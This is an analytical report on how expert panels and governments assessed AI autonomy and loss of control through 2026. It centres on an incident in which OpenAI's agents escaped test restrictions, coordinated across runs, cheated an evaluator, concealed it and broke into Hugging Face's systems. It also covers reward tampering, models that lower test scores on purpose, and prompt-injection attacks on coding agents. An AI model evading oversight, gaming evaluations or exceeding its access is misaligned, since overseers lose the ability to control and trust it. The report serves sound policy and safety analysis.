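When the UN panel and the Safety Report agree about a risk, their agreement is much weaker evidence than independent confirmation would be, because some of the same people worked on both. At least five of the UN panel's 40 members also worked on the Safety Report: Bengio, Hoda Heidari, Teresa Ludermir, Balaraman Ravindran and Bernhard Schölkopf. Amandeep Singh Gill, who coordinates the UN panel's secretariat, was the UN's nominee to the Safety Report's advisory panel in 2025. Mila, which helps to run the Safety Report, says that several members of its community also contributed to the UN report.

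The UN panel cites the Safety Report at least six times, including for the evidence dilemma, so the two reports don't support that argument independently. The Singapore Consensus isn't an independent third opinion either, because Casper and Mindermann worked on it and on the Safety Report.

The UN panel's agreement still has some value, as a second round of peer review does, because most of its members had no part in the Safety Report. Some come from countries that nominated nobody to it, such as Egypt, Pakistan and Russia. Members also bring other expertise. The United Nations' *Panel Members*, for instance, describes Sonia Livingstone as an expert on children's rights. They could have rejected Bengio's account of the risks, and the published text suggests that they broadly accepted it, although the disclaimer makes it impossible to tell which members accepted which claim.

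Two panels with no members in common would still share much of their evidence, because few organisations test the most capable models. Repetition can also make a figure seem better supported than it is. In Geneva, Costa Rica's representative credited the UN panel with her estimate of how many countries are left out of AI governance discussions, which the panel had taken from the UN's trade and development body. Her figures on notable AI models also came through the panel, from Stanford University's AI Index.

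For 2026, Bengio's team dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects from the Safety Report, partly so that it would complement the work of the UN panel, which covers a wider range of subjects. The remaining overlap is mostly in what AI systems can do and the dangers of the most advanced ones, where the UN panel relies most on the Safety Report. The panel's 2027 report could provide a better check on the Safety Report's findings if panel members who had no part in the Safety Report assessed the original experiments themselves.

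## What have experts concluded about the autonomy of today's AI?

The expert assessments share so many authors that they are more useful for tracing how opinion changed than for confirming one another. In January 2025, the first International AI Safety Report said that existing systems lacked the ability to escape human control. By September 2026, the UN's scientific panel said there was no assurance that humans could reliably control the AI agents already in use.

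### Five verdicts in date order

The first Safety Report found broad agreement that general-purpose AI could not yet cause a loss of control, but wide disagreement about whether it might do so within several years. When the report came out, agents could reliably finish only coding tasks that take a human programmer less than ten minutes.

By February 2026 the figure had risen to about half an hour for some coding tasks, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). They called performance "jagged" because systems that could answer expert questions in mathematics still failed to count the objects in a picture or to recover from a basic mistake in a long piece of work. They still thought existing systems lacked the abilities needed for a loss of control, which they defined narrowly as a situation with no clear way back, though the systems were getting better at working alone. They also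 warned that reliable safety testing before release had become harder, so developers could miss a dangerous ability.

At the New Delhi summit that same month, Bengio explained what had changed since the first edition. According to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026), he pointed to the rapid rise of agents that can work for long periods, use credentials and the internet, and interact with one another, all with less human oversight. An incident with these features began about three months later.

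In the preliminary report that the United Nations published on 1 July, the panel's members describe a benchmark of AI research engineering on which agents outperformed human researchers at tasks of up to two hours, but the agents' success rate fell on eight-hour tasks. The members write that the risk of losing control of one or more agents grows significantly as people give systems more freedom to act, and that current oversight methods cannot adequately manage this risk. They see no scientific guarantee that agents will follow instructions, and growing evidence that agents sometimes don't.

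The second Singapore Consensus, also published in July, mostly discusses what to research, not how likely a disaster is. But it treats AI behaviour that undermines human control as an early warning of loss of control. It adds that developers increasingly use AI to oversee other AI, so the people in charge may struggle to check that oversight.

The latest of the five verdicts is *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a thematic brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI dated 21 September 2026. It deals with an incident that summer in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

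| Text | Length of task | Reliability | Loss of control with existing systems | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Safety Report, January 2025 | Under 10 minutes | Reliable on some coding tasks | Not yet possible | Broad agreement about the present, none about the next several years |
| Bengio and colleagues, February 2026 | About half an hour | Reliable on some coding tasks, but with failures at simple ones | Not yet possible, though relevant abilities are improving | Less trust in tests before release |
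| United Nations panel, July 2026 | Two hours in AI research | Success falls at eight hours | A growing risk that oversight cannot adequately manage | Broad consensus among members |
| Singapore Consensus, July 2026 | Autonomy rising since 2025 | A gap between test results and real use | Early warnings | Broad consensus on research priorities |
| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, September 2026 | Several days of activity in one incident | Greater ability can make unwanted behaviour more effective | No assurance of reliable control | No estimate of probability or timing |

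### How fast are the tasks getting longer?

The UN panel's members cite a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can finish doubled every four to seven months. They illustrate the trend with data from METR, an American research organisation that tests AI agents. METR times human experts on a set of tasks, then calculates the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time. Length is measured by how long the human experts take, so an agent might finish a "two-hour task" in a few minutes.

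If the length of the tasks that agents can finish doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) in t months. Doubling every four months would make tasks about eight times longer in a year, and doubling every seven months would make them about three times longer. The rise from under ten minutes to half an hour between the two Safety Reports fits either rate.

The members write that, if the trend continues, agents will "soon" finish tasks that take human programmers days or weeks. Going from half-hour tasks to tasks of one working week (40 hours) requires a little over six doublings. That would take about two years at the faster rate and more than three and a half at the slower one, so a government's plans should depend a good deal on which rate it expects. In the METR data, the doubling time fell from 6.6 months before October 2024 to 4.6 months afterwards, which supports the faster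 rate. An index that combines about 40 benchmarks also rose nearly twice as fast after April 2024 as before.

A past trend cannot show that the same growth will continue. The panel's members mention a "double shortage" of energy and high-quality data that hampers steady progress. The METR tasks come from software engineering and research, where a computer can often check the result. Agents may improve more slowly at work such as negotiating a contract, where a computer cannot score thousands of practice attempts.

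### From benchmark to reliable work

Estimates of the task length agents can manage also depend on how often they must succeed. Suppose an agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, and that it finishes half of all four-hour tasks. Its success rate on a task of t hours is then 0.5^(t/4):

- half an hour: 92%
- four hours: 50%
- eight hours: 25%
- 40 hours: 0.1%

The same agent could therefore be described as both "reliable at half an hour" and "able to do four-hour tasks". If its user needed it to succeed 99% of the time, its limit would be tasks of about three and a half minutes. The model is crude, because agents can sometimes repair their mistakes and tasks of equal length differ in difficulty. But it explains why long tasks are so hard for a system that recovers badly from errors, which is what Bengio and colleagues observed.

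How much reliability matters depends on the use. A programmer who can test the code may accept an agent that succeeds half the time, but a hospital that lets an agent change prescriptions would not. A criminal may not need a reliable agent, since most attacks can fail as long as one works. Low reliability therefore limits the economic value of agents more than it limits their misuse.

Benchmarks differ from real work in other ways. Models may have memorised public answers during training. Many tests are now so easy for AI that they can't separate a very capable model from a better one. Testing the model alone also leaves out the tools, surroundings and people that affect its behaviour in use, so the United Nations panel wants evaluators to test the whole deployed system. For example, a benchmark without an attacker would not reveal that coding agents can be tricked by instructions hidden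 in material they read. In attacks of this kind, widely used agents ran malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts.

Most of these problems make agents look better than they are, but published results can also understate what agents can do because they quickly go out of date. The panel's members call the results on two-hour and eight-hour tasks "a floor, not a ceiling" because AI had improved since their publication.

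### Models that recognise a test

Some models can now distinguish tests from real use, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Bengio and colleagues report that this has become more common, as has exploiting loopholes in tests. The UN panel's members warn that a model could lower its own scores on tests of dangerous abilities, whether or not a person instructed it to.

Test results could be much less informative if the agent recognises that it is being tested. Suppose a laboratory runs an agent 1,000 times and it never breaks a rule. By a common statistical rule of thumb, the true rate of violations is then probably below 3 in 1,000, or 0.3%. But if the agent recognised 950 of the runs as tests, and would have behaved well in those whatever it does elsewhere, only the other 50 are useful evidence. Those 50 support a limit of only 3 in 50, or 6%, and the laboratory wouldn't know which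 runs they were.

If a model recognises that it is being tested, a good result is weaker evidence of how it behaves outside the test, and this matters more for more capable models. The result may still be accurate, because a model with this evaluation awareness may behave the same way in both settings.

The United Nations panel describes several partial remedies. Testers can read the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, but this helps only if the text faithfully reflects how the model reached its answer. They can also train a second program to read the model's internal activity and estimate whether the model is being honest. Outsiders can't do this for a closed model unless the company gives them deeper access. Companies can monitor a system after release, but by then any harm it causes affects real users. None of these methods is enough when applied to a single agent, because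 testing one agent cannot detect risks that emerge when several act together.

### Singapore's ten principles for managing agents

The scientists in Singapore addressed this practical problem in a companion report on the risks of agents, which sets out ten principles. These draw on advice from leading developers and on rules or guidance from China, the European Union, Singapore and the United States. The right-hand column below gives the ordinary meaning of each principle.

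| Stage | Principle | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Design and development | Least privilege | An agent has only the access that its task requires |
| | Traceable identity | Others can tell which agent acted and on whose behalf |
| | Auditability | Records let an investigator reconstruct what happened |
| Testing and deployment | Validated deployment | The operator checks that an agent is fit for a job before using it |
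| | Adversarial resilience | An agent keeps working properly when someone tries to trick or hijack it |
| | Multi-agent stability | Agents that interact don't produce harm together |
| Operation and monitoring | Runtime assurance | The operator checks an agent's behaviour while it works |
| | Interruptibility | People can stop an agent safely |
| | Legibility | People can understand what an agent is doing and why |
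| | Human oversight | People supervise an agent and can overrule it |

The contributors say that some of the ten principles are well established and already have compatible tools. They say practice is least mature for systems of several agents and for agentic supply chains, meaning the models, tools and services from different companies that make up one agent. Multi-agent stability is therefore the weakest of the ten principles. Weak supply-chain practice affects several principles at once. For example, an operator can hardly audit an agent if one of its suppliers keeps no records.

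Groups of agents are hard to test partly because the number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of agents. Ten agents form 45 pairs and 1,000 agents form almost half a million, not counting larger groups. The United Nations panel lists miscoordination, conflict and collusion among the possible results of these interactions.

Nobody has yet turned human oversight into a requirement that an inspector could measure, with clear expectations about when people must intervene and what they must be able to reverse. The UN panel's members point out that adding a human reviewer at every step does not automatically improve the outcome. They want people to concentrate on decisions that involve great uncertainty, ethical judgement or results that no program can check.

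Costa Rica's representative had asked governments in Geneva for something close to traceable identity, which legislators can put into law by requiring agents to carry an identifier. Few of the other principles are ready to become law as directly. For example, it would be much harder to write a rule against harmful interactions that researchers can't yet predict.

### The incident and the three conditions

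Between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and evaluations got past network restrictions and communicated between runs that were meant to stay separate. They cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and they compromised parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. No human directed the individual steps. OpenAI disclosed the incident in July. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI drew on statements by both companies, an independent investigation by METR and wider research for its account.

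The panel begins by distinguishing two kinds of failure, in a passage that Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes at length. In the first, a system gives a wrong answer because it lacks knowledge, misunderstands the request or makes a random mistake. Developers can often fix this by making the system more competent. The second, which researchers call misalignment, can occur when a capable system's actions work together towards a goal that conflicts with what its user wants. Greater competence can worsen misalignment, because the system gets better at pursuing the wrong goal.

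In a statement published with the brief, Bengio says researchers have long warned that three conditions could lead to loss of control. All three, he says, came together that summer. The panel's evidence for each is as follows:

- **A misaligned goal.** OpenAI's developers had not assigned the agents the goal of cheating on the evaluation and concealing the evidence, but the agents pursued it together.
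- **The capability to pursue it.** The agents escaped a restricted testing environment, reached the internet and gained access to real systems. They kept this up over several days and many runs.
- **An environment that allows it.** Network isolation, the handling of credentials, monitoring and the response to the incident all failed at once.

The evidence for the first condition is the most important, because a security lapse could account for the other two. Cooperativa's *ONU alerta* (2026), a Chilean news report, quotes the panel as calling the behaviour "malicious conduct" because the agents identified the actions as unauthorised in their written reasoning, and the record of their behaviour shows that they carried them out anyway and tried to hide them. According to Cooperativa, the panel also says that the agents lack human-like consciousness, emotion and moral understanding, so "malicious"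 is best read as a description of what they did rather than of their state of mind.

The panel suggests that training could give agents misaligned goals without anyone intending it. Developers train agents by rewarding them for good results, and an agent can learn to get the reward without doing the intended work, which is known as reward hacking. In reward tampering, the agent interferes with the process that assigns the reward. For instance, a coding agent rewarded for passing tests might write code that works only for those tests, or alter the tests themselves.

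### Why the panel makes no prediction

In its announcement *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI treats the incident as evidence of two problems. The "default interpretation" is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity and that safeguards are not keeping up with AI's abilities. The more serious concern is that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. If so, better security may stop working once agents can understand the safeguards and plan around them.

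The panel does not predict a severe loss of control or estimate when one might happen, but it does not treat that uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable. Its members worry about agents that plan better, run for longer without supervision and are harder to monitor.

This caution is justified because the panel would need to know how many similar runs ended harmlessly, and how many violations nobody noticed, to turn one incident into a probability. The panel points out that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. Sharing incident reports, one of the aviation practices the panel describes, would help to fill this gap.

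The brief gives no probability, so a finance ministry cannot use it to decide how much to spend on precautions. The panel offers decision-makers options from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity but makes no recommendations. Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* went further, reporting that the UN had called for a comprehensive review of AI. It also said that AI safety "must" no longer be just a matter for companies, whereas the panel had suggested only that it "may be becoming" a matter of collective security.

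### Did anyone lose control?

Bengio said the conditions for a loss of control had come together, which is a weaker claim than saying one had happened. Cooperativa's headline says the attack reflects a loss of control, but its article describes a warning about a possible future loss.

The answer depends on the definition. The panel's broad definition requires only that people can't reliably steer, restrain or halt an AI system. OpenAI's restrictions failed to constrain its agents for a time, so the incident arguably fits that definition. It does not fit the Safety Report's narrower one, because people did stop the agents.

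*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), published before the incident, offers a way to avoid this choice by grading cases on severity (how many people an event affects and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). The summer's incident ranks well below a catastrophe on both measures, but it was still serious because the agents reached another company's systems and kept going for several days.

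Bengio's three conditions also fit on a scale, because each can be more or less true. All three were present and people still regained control, so the conditions alone aren't enough to cause a severe loss. The outcome might have been different if any one of them had been stronger, for example if the agents had been better at hiding or the systems had been monitored even less.

### Bad security or bad training?

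Some of the incident has a less alarming explanation. Hindustan Times stresses that the agents were taking part in a cybersecurity test and were probably "not acting out of spontaneous malice". An agent trained and told to find weaknesses in software may well look for them in systems outside the test. The test setting also qualifies Bengio's remark that the conditions met "in a real system, not a laboratory", because the agents reached real systems from a company's internal tests, under conditions that most users would never create.

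This explains why the agents were good at breaking into computers and looking for ways to do it. It explains the concealment less well, because hiding evidence from the evaluator wasn't part of the exercise. The panel relies on that difference when it treats the incident as misalignment.

United Nations University, in a post about agents in general, describes another way the same behaviour could arise. It says agents' apparent reasoning comes from predicting one piece of text after another, even when developers add planning and memory. Over a long chain of actions, an instruction can lose influence, or the pressure to solve the immediate problem can override it. An agent could then break a rule without having a stable goal of its own.

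The agents' written reasoning is evidence that they hadn't simply forgotten the rule, because they described the actions as unauthorised before taking them. They may still have put solving the problem ahead of following the rule. No one can be certain that such reasoning shows what caused the behaviour, as the panel's members warned in July. Here, though, the record of the agents' actions supports the reasoning, which makes the panel's case much stronger than the reasoning alone would.

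The disagreement matters because the remedy depends on the cause. If the main cause was poor security, companies already know most of what to do. The Singapore contributors wrote in July that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. Least privilege would address much of what went wrong with credentials and network access, and runtime assurance would address the monitoring failures. If the main cause was training, those measures would contain the problem for a while but not remove it.

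Both causes probably contributed. The panel argues for combining several layers of safeguards, which makes sense under either explanation. Qinghua Lu, one of its members, says incident reporting and independent scrutiny have worked in aviation and medicine but may not be enough for more capable agents. Communication between separate runs is the hardest part for companies to prevent with familiar methods, because it falls under multi-agent stability, the principle with the least mature practice.

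### What changed in the systems and what changed in the experts' judgement

The length of coding tasks that AI agents can reliably finish more than tripled between the two Safety Reports. On CyberGym, which tests whether agents can reproduce known software flaws, the best success rate rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in a year, according to the United Nations. Companies also released many more agents in 2025 and gave them more autonomy, so more systems had both the ability and the opportunity to cause trouble.

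The verdicts also shifted partly because the questions were different. The Safety Report asked whether AI could escape control with no clear way to regain it, while the UN panel asked in September whether humans could reliably direct, constrain or stop AI. Someone assessing the same agent on the same day could answer "not yet" to the first question and "we can't be sure" to the second.

The experts also shifted the burden of proof towards showing that AI is safe. In January 2025 experts judged that systems lacked dangerous abilities. By July 2026 the UN panel emphasised that nobody could guarantee that agents would obey. Nobody could have guaranteed this in January 2025 either, but the shift is reasonable because a claim that a system can't do something depends on tests, and those tests have become less trustworthy.

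The main change between the panel's two publications was in what its members knew. In the preliminary report, published on 1 July, their main example of AI violating safety instructions came from laboratory experiments in which systems did so to avoid being shut down. By September they had a documented incident with AI agents that involved two companies' real systems, but it had begun in May, before the preliminary report came out.

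In their next annual report, the panel's members could give a verdict under both definitions of loss of control and state the success rate used for every task length they quote. This would make the report easier to compare with the earlier texts.

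## What have governments themselves agreed about AI autonomy?

Governments agreed their most specific wording on AI escaping human control in May 2024, eight months before the first International AI Safety Report found that existing systems couldn't escape control. Over the next two years experts became more worried, while the summit declarations stopped mentioning control. Some governments returned to the subject in September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems, but far fewer than had endorsed the New Delhi declaration.

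### What four summits said about control

| Summit text | Countries | Closest wording on control |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 27 | Systems that may "evade human oversight", including by "autonomous replication" |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | 58 | AI should be "safe, secure and trustworthy" |
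| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | 86 at first | "potential security aspects" of AI |

At Bletchley, governments mentioned problems of control but did not describe them. They encouraged developers to be open about how they plan to measure and monitor harmful capabilities, "in particular to prevent misuse and issues of control", according to the text that IT-Online reprinted.

In Seoul six months later, the ministers recognised that severe risks could come from a system able or inclined to evade human oversight, whether by getting round its safeguards, deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They put this danger alongside AI that helps "non-state actors" to make or use chemical or biological weapons, which the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* also lists as a severe risk. The passage on copying is close to a red line that scientists had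 proposed in Beijing two months before, but the ministers did not adopt the ban the scientists wanted.

The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), issued in Paris, includes none of this. Katz (2025), in *US, UK refuse to sign AI summit communique calling for 'global governance'*, reported that its priorities include AI that is "safe, secure and trustworthy" and better coordination of international governance, but they do not include control. A government can want trustworthy AI without accepting that a system might act against the people using it. A note at the top limits the statement to civil uses, so it takes no position on weapons either.

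The New Delhi text, which Bhavsar reprints in full, does not contain the words "control", "oversight" or "autonomy". Its section on secure and trusted AI recognises "the importance of security in AI systems". In computing, security usually means protecting a system from attackers, which is a different problem from keeping people safe from the system.

### Changed priorities, or the price of a longer list?

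One explanation is that governments' priorities moved from safety to growth. Another is that hosts wanted more countries to sign their statements, so they dropped whatever might deter a country from signing.

The second explanation fits only some of the statements. The wording on control disappeared as the lists grew from 27 countries to 58 and then to 86, but the Seoul wording is much stronger than Bletchley's even though those two lists are almost the same length. The difference may depend on which countries endorsed each text, because China endorsed Bletchley's but not Seoul's, for reasons that are unknown.

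The Paris summit is harder to explain by a wish for a long list of signatories. France had endorsed both earlier texts and could have reused the Bletchley sentence on control, which China, India and the United States had already accepted. Diplomats usually find previously agreed wording the easiest to include. Countries new to the process might have objected, but a country with no frontier AI company has little reason to oppose a sentence about frontier AI. The two best-known refusals to sign came from the United States and the United Kingdom, which had accepted stronger wording in Seoul nine months earlier.

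Katz's report supports the first explanation. A paragraph about machines evading oversight would have suited neither President Emmanuel Macron nor the American vice-president, JD Vance. Macron worried that Europe was falling behind in AI, and he used the summit to promote €109 billion of AI projects in France. Vance attacked foreign governments for "tightening the screws" on American technology companies.

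A change of priorities therefore explains the Paris statement better than the wish for a long list of signatories does. That wish probably mattered more in New Delhi, where India delayed publication to collect more names. The two explanations overlap, since a long list was one of India's priorities.

### The texts of autumn 2026

Between September and November 2026, groups of governments published several texts on advanced AI outside the summit series. The texts differ on whether autonomy is a danger.

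| Text or talks | Parties | Treatment of AI autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, 21 September | Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates; European Commission | A danger |
| US-China dialogue on AI, September | China, United States | A danger in one use, nuclear weapons, under an understanding of 2024 |
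| Kyoto Vision, October | Argentina, Bulgaria, Chile, Cyprus, Germany, Greece, Indonesia, Italy, Japan, Kazakhstan, New Zealand, Poland, Singapore, South Korea, United Arab Emirates, United Kingdom, United States | A goal, for scientific experiments |
| Paris Call for AI Safety, 9 November | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Netherlands, Norway; companies and civil society groups | A danger |
| San Francisco Declaration, 15 November | Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, United Arab Emirates, United Kingdom, United States | Absent from the US State Department's account |

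Singapore and the United Arab Emirates joined the September call, the Kyoto Vision and the San Francisco Declaration. Germany and Kazakhstan joined the September call and the Kyoto Vision within about two weeks. The positions in these statements may be compatible, since a laboratory can let AI run its experiments while people choose the goals and can stop the work.

### The Finnish and Norwegian call

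President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched their call during the UN General Assembly. Its central sentence is that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". The leaders mention AI systems "circumventing testing safeguards" and breaking into real systems, an apparent reference to the Hugging Face incident, though they name no company. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) sets out three requests:

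- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that countries in every region can draw on scientific expertise.
- UN member states should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

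Under the first request, a test that a company writes into its own protocol is mandatory only as long as the company keeps the protocol, and the leaders don't promise to pass laws requiring one. The second request applies to the signatories' own governments but sets no date. As Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out, the call isn't binding, creates no agency and doesn't specify the thresholds.

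News reports made the call sound bigger than it was. The President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), the official announcement in Finnish, counts 22 leaders from 20 countries, while the news agency dpa-AFX wrote that 22 countries had adopted the call. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. The leaders asked UN members only to explore an institution, but dpa-AFX wrote that the call indicated the need for an independent supervisory body. Hindustan Times and others reported that the institution should belong to the UN, which the leaders didn't say.

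Stubb left that open on purpose. He told Politico, according to a summary in *AI* from the Greek news site enikos.gr, that he would prefer a body within the UN similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. But he didn't want some governments to reject the idea merely because the UN was involved, which enikos.gr took as a reference to President Trump. This is rare direct evidence of an organiser choosing vaguer wording to keep the support of more countries. The leaders also did not ask companies to slow or pause AI development.

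Only nine of the 20 countries had endorsed the ministers' statement in Seoul, and 18 of the 27 that endorsed it were missing, including France, India, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. China was missing too. ChannelNews' *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale* (2026) suggests that some of these governments may have preferred to lead their own initiative. The British prime minister said he would rather develop safety standards through the G20, which Britain chairs in 2027. France had its own text seven weeks later.

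### France returns to loss of control

On 9 November 2026 Macron brought together about 50 participants, some of them by video. They included leaders from eight other countries, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. The meeting ended with the Paris Call for AI Safety, which ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) describes in detail.

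The signatories agreed to build a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models. The evaluations will focus especially on cyberattacks, on nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons, and on scenarios in which humans lose control of AI. Signatories will publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and collect them in a public repository. They also promised better early warnings of serious incidents, including possible losses of control, and governments plan confidential channels for whistleblowers.

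Developers made the most concrete promise about control, agreeing to set up mechanisms for interrupting their models. They also agreed to tell the public about known risks and to let qualified outsiders evaluate their systems. The French presidency says this is the first declaration to bring together companies' commitments to a coordinated international response. That depends on whether one counts the joint safety commitments AI companies made in Seoul in 2024.

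Macron had chaired the 2025 summit whose statement left out control, so his government's priorities had evidently changed. His emphasis still differed from the UN panel's. In an interview quoted in Journal du Net's *Emmanuel Macron appelle à interdire l'IA présentant un risque pour les enfants* (2026), the dangers he lists are to children, to "democratic security" and to national security, and he says France is helping to start the regulation of frontier AI.

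Only six countries signed, compared with 58 in February 2025. Five of the six had already joined the Finnish and Norwegian call, so France was the only new one. dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken* reports that Bessent took part in the meeting along with British and Japanese leaders, but it lists none of their countries as signatories.

This small number is consistent with the idea that strong wording reduces endorsements, but other parts of the text may also have deterred governments. Policymakers committed to clarifying who is liable for large-scale harm, including cross-border harm, and that could worry a finance ministry more than a test for loss of control. The Call remains open, so the list may grow.

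### Autonomy as a goal in Kyoto

In the Kyoto Vision for a Golden Age of Science, 17 countries welcomed AI that works alone. According to dpa-AFX's *International Coalition Endorses Kyoto Vision For A Golden Age Of Science* (2026), the vision's supporters expect "super intelligence" to "enable autonomous experimentation at scale". An autonomous laboratory might choose a chemical mixture, have robots prepare it, measure the result and use that to choose the next mixture, without waiting for a researcher.

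"Super intelligence" here covers AI that scientists already use, although the term often means AI that far exceeds human ability. The ministers recognised that this AI is already speeding up research, according to IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026). They pledged to give researchers more access to it, along with data, computing power and laboratory equipment. They also encouraged research institutions to try out different levels of autonomy for human scientists.

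Neither account mentions oversight of autonomous experiments. The omission isn't surprising, because the initiative's leader was Michael Kratsios, the White House official who had told the New Delhi summit that the United States rejected global governance of AI. But it leaves a gap, because AI that runs biology experiments without supervision could also help someone make a pathogen, and the Seoul ministers had treated help with biological weapons as a severe risk. Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States are among the countries that endorsed both texts.

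### Whose control worries the San Francisco signatories?

Ten countries signed the San Francisco Declaration at a meeting of Pax Silica, the supply-chain alliance that India had joined in February. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) relays the State Department's account of it. The signatories want to protect sensitive technology, such as the software, materials and manufacturing skills needed for AI, and critical infrastructure, including ports, energy networks and communications.

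The governments worry about hostile countries or companies controlling these systems. They warn that "hostile control" of the systems, or exposure of the data passing through them, could do serious economic harm. The State Department's summary contains nothing about an AI system itself taking control.

Some of the same measures could still help with AI agents. Protecting a port's computers from foreign hackers also makes them harder for a stray agent to enter. The declaration proposes five working groups, and the one on the security and resilience of AI is the most obvious place for members to raise the behaviour of agents.

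### The United States and China

Trump and President Xi Jinping of China were due to meet in Washington three days after the launch of the Finnish and Norwegian call. Their governments also began a dialogue on AI that autumn, but agreeing to talk doesn't commit either of them to a view on autonomous AI.

The clearest position shared by the United States and China dates from 2024. Their leaders agreed that year that humans, not AI, must control decisions about using nuclear weapons, according to the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign document. Trump and Xi also discussed the need for guardrails on AI at a summit earlier in 2026.

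The nuclear understanding covers what people may hand over to a machine, and a government can comply with it by leaving a human in charge of the launch decision. It doesn't cover a system that gains access nobody gave it, as happened at Hugging Face. Still, it shows that the two countries can agree to limit autonomy when the use is narrow and a disaster would affect them both.

### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

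Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, run the campaign for a much broader agreement. They launched it in September 2025 with more than 200 signatories, including ten Nobel laureates and senior staff from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, though the heads of those companies didn't sign. By July 2026, more than 300 prominent people and over 90 organisations supported it. The signatories ask governments to agree on red lines for AI and make them "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026.

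The campaign doesn't endorse any particular red line, because it wants scientists and diplomats to define them. It gives examples of red lines on how people use AI, such as a ban on giving it authority to launch nuclear weapons, and on what AI systems themselves can do. One example of the second kind repeats the Beijing scientists' ban on self-copying AI. Another, the "termination principle", would prohibit developing a system that people can't shut down immediately if they lose meaningful control over it.

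The closest commitment to the termination principle is the developers' promise in the Paris Call to set up ways of interrupting their models. But a company could keep that promise with a mechanism that fails when an agent has copied itself elsewhere. The red line would forbid the system in that case.

The campaign mainly argues that rival states should at least be able to agree on red lines, since no country wants a disaster that crosses borders. It cites the treaties on nuclear and biological weapons that states negotiated during the Cold War, and the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, which smaller powers and campaigners achieved without the largest military powers.

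The mine treaty is a weak precedent for a ban on self-copying AI. Each country that joined gave up its own mines, so the treaty did some good even without the countries that have the largest armies. A ban on self-copying AI would have to cover the few companies able to build it, most of which are in the United States or China. Other countries could refuse to let in products that break the rules, but they would lose access to the best AI.

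Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* predicted at the launch that American opposition would keep the call from achieving much. It quoted the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which criticises international efforts for promoting "burdensome regulations". The campaigners cite the same plan in their favour because it calls for better evaluation of AI, which governments could use to set thresholds. But a government can support tests without supporting international limits, so Transformer's reading is more convincing.

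The campaign suggested several routes to an agreement. By late November 2026 they had led to the following:

- **The New Delhi summit** could have endorsed a first set of red lines. Its declaration contains none.
- **The UN Dialogue in Geneva** could have defined red lines in an outcome document. The co-chairs' four areas of convergence don't include any.
- **The UN scientific panel** could have published a brief on red lines. Its first brief, in September, was about loss of control and made no recommendations.
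- **A group of willing countries** could have promoted the idea. The September call refers to capability thresholds without setting them, and the Paris Call, as reported, prohibits nothing.
- **A General Assembly resolution or a ministerial statement** could have opened negotiations by the end of the year. The nearest thing is the committee resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons, which covers one of the campaign's examples.

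Even if the last route had succeeded completely, governments would only have been starting negotiations at the end of 2026. The campaign had demanded working, enforceable limits by then, so its plan was more modest than its demand. With about five weeks left, that demand looked out of reach.

The campaigners report progress. They held six workshops in five countries and spoke with diplomats from more than 20 countries. They say the same six subjects, including loss of control and autonomous weapons, came up independently at each workshop. "Independently" overstates this, since one campaign organised all the workshops and its own examples cover many of the same subjects.

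A brief from the UN panel might carry more weight with governments, but the panel's co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, have both signed the Global Call. A government that opposes red lines could use this to question the panel's neutrality.

### How far the texts are from the experts' findings

The UN panel published its brief on the day that Stubb and Støre launched their call. The leaders wrote that AI must *remain* under human control. The panel's experts had found no assurance that people could reliably control the agents already in use. The leaders were stating an aim, so the panel's finding doesn't contradict them, but "remain" suggests that governments already have this control and only need to preserve it.

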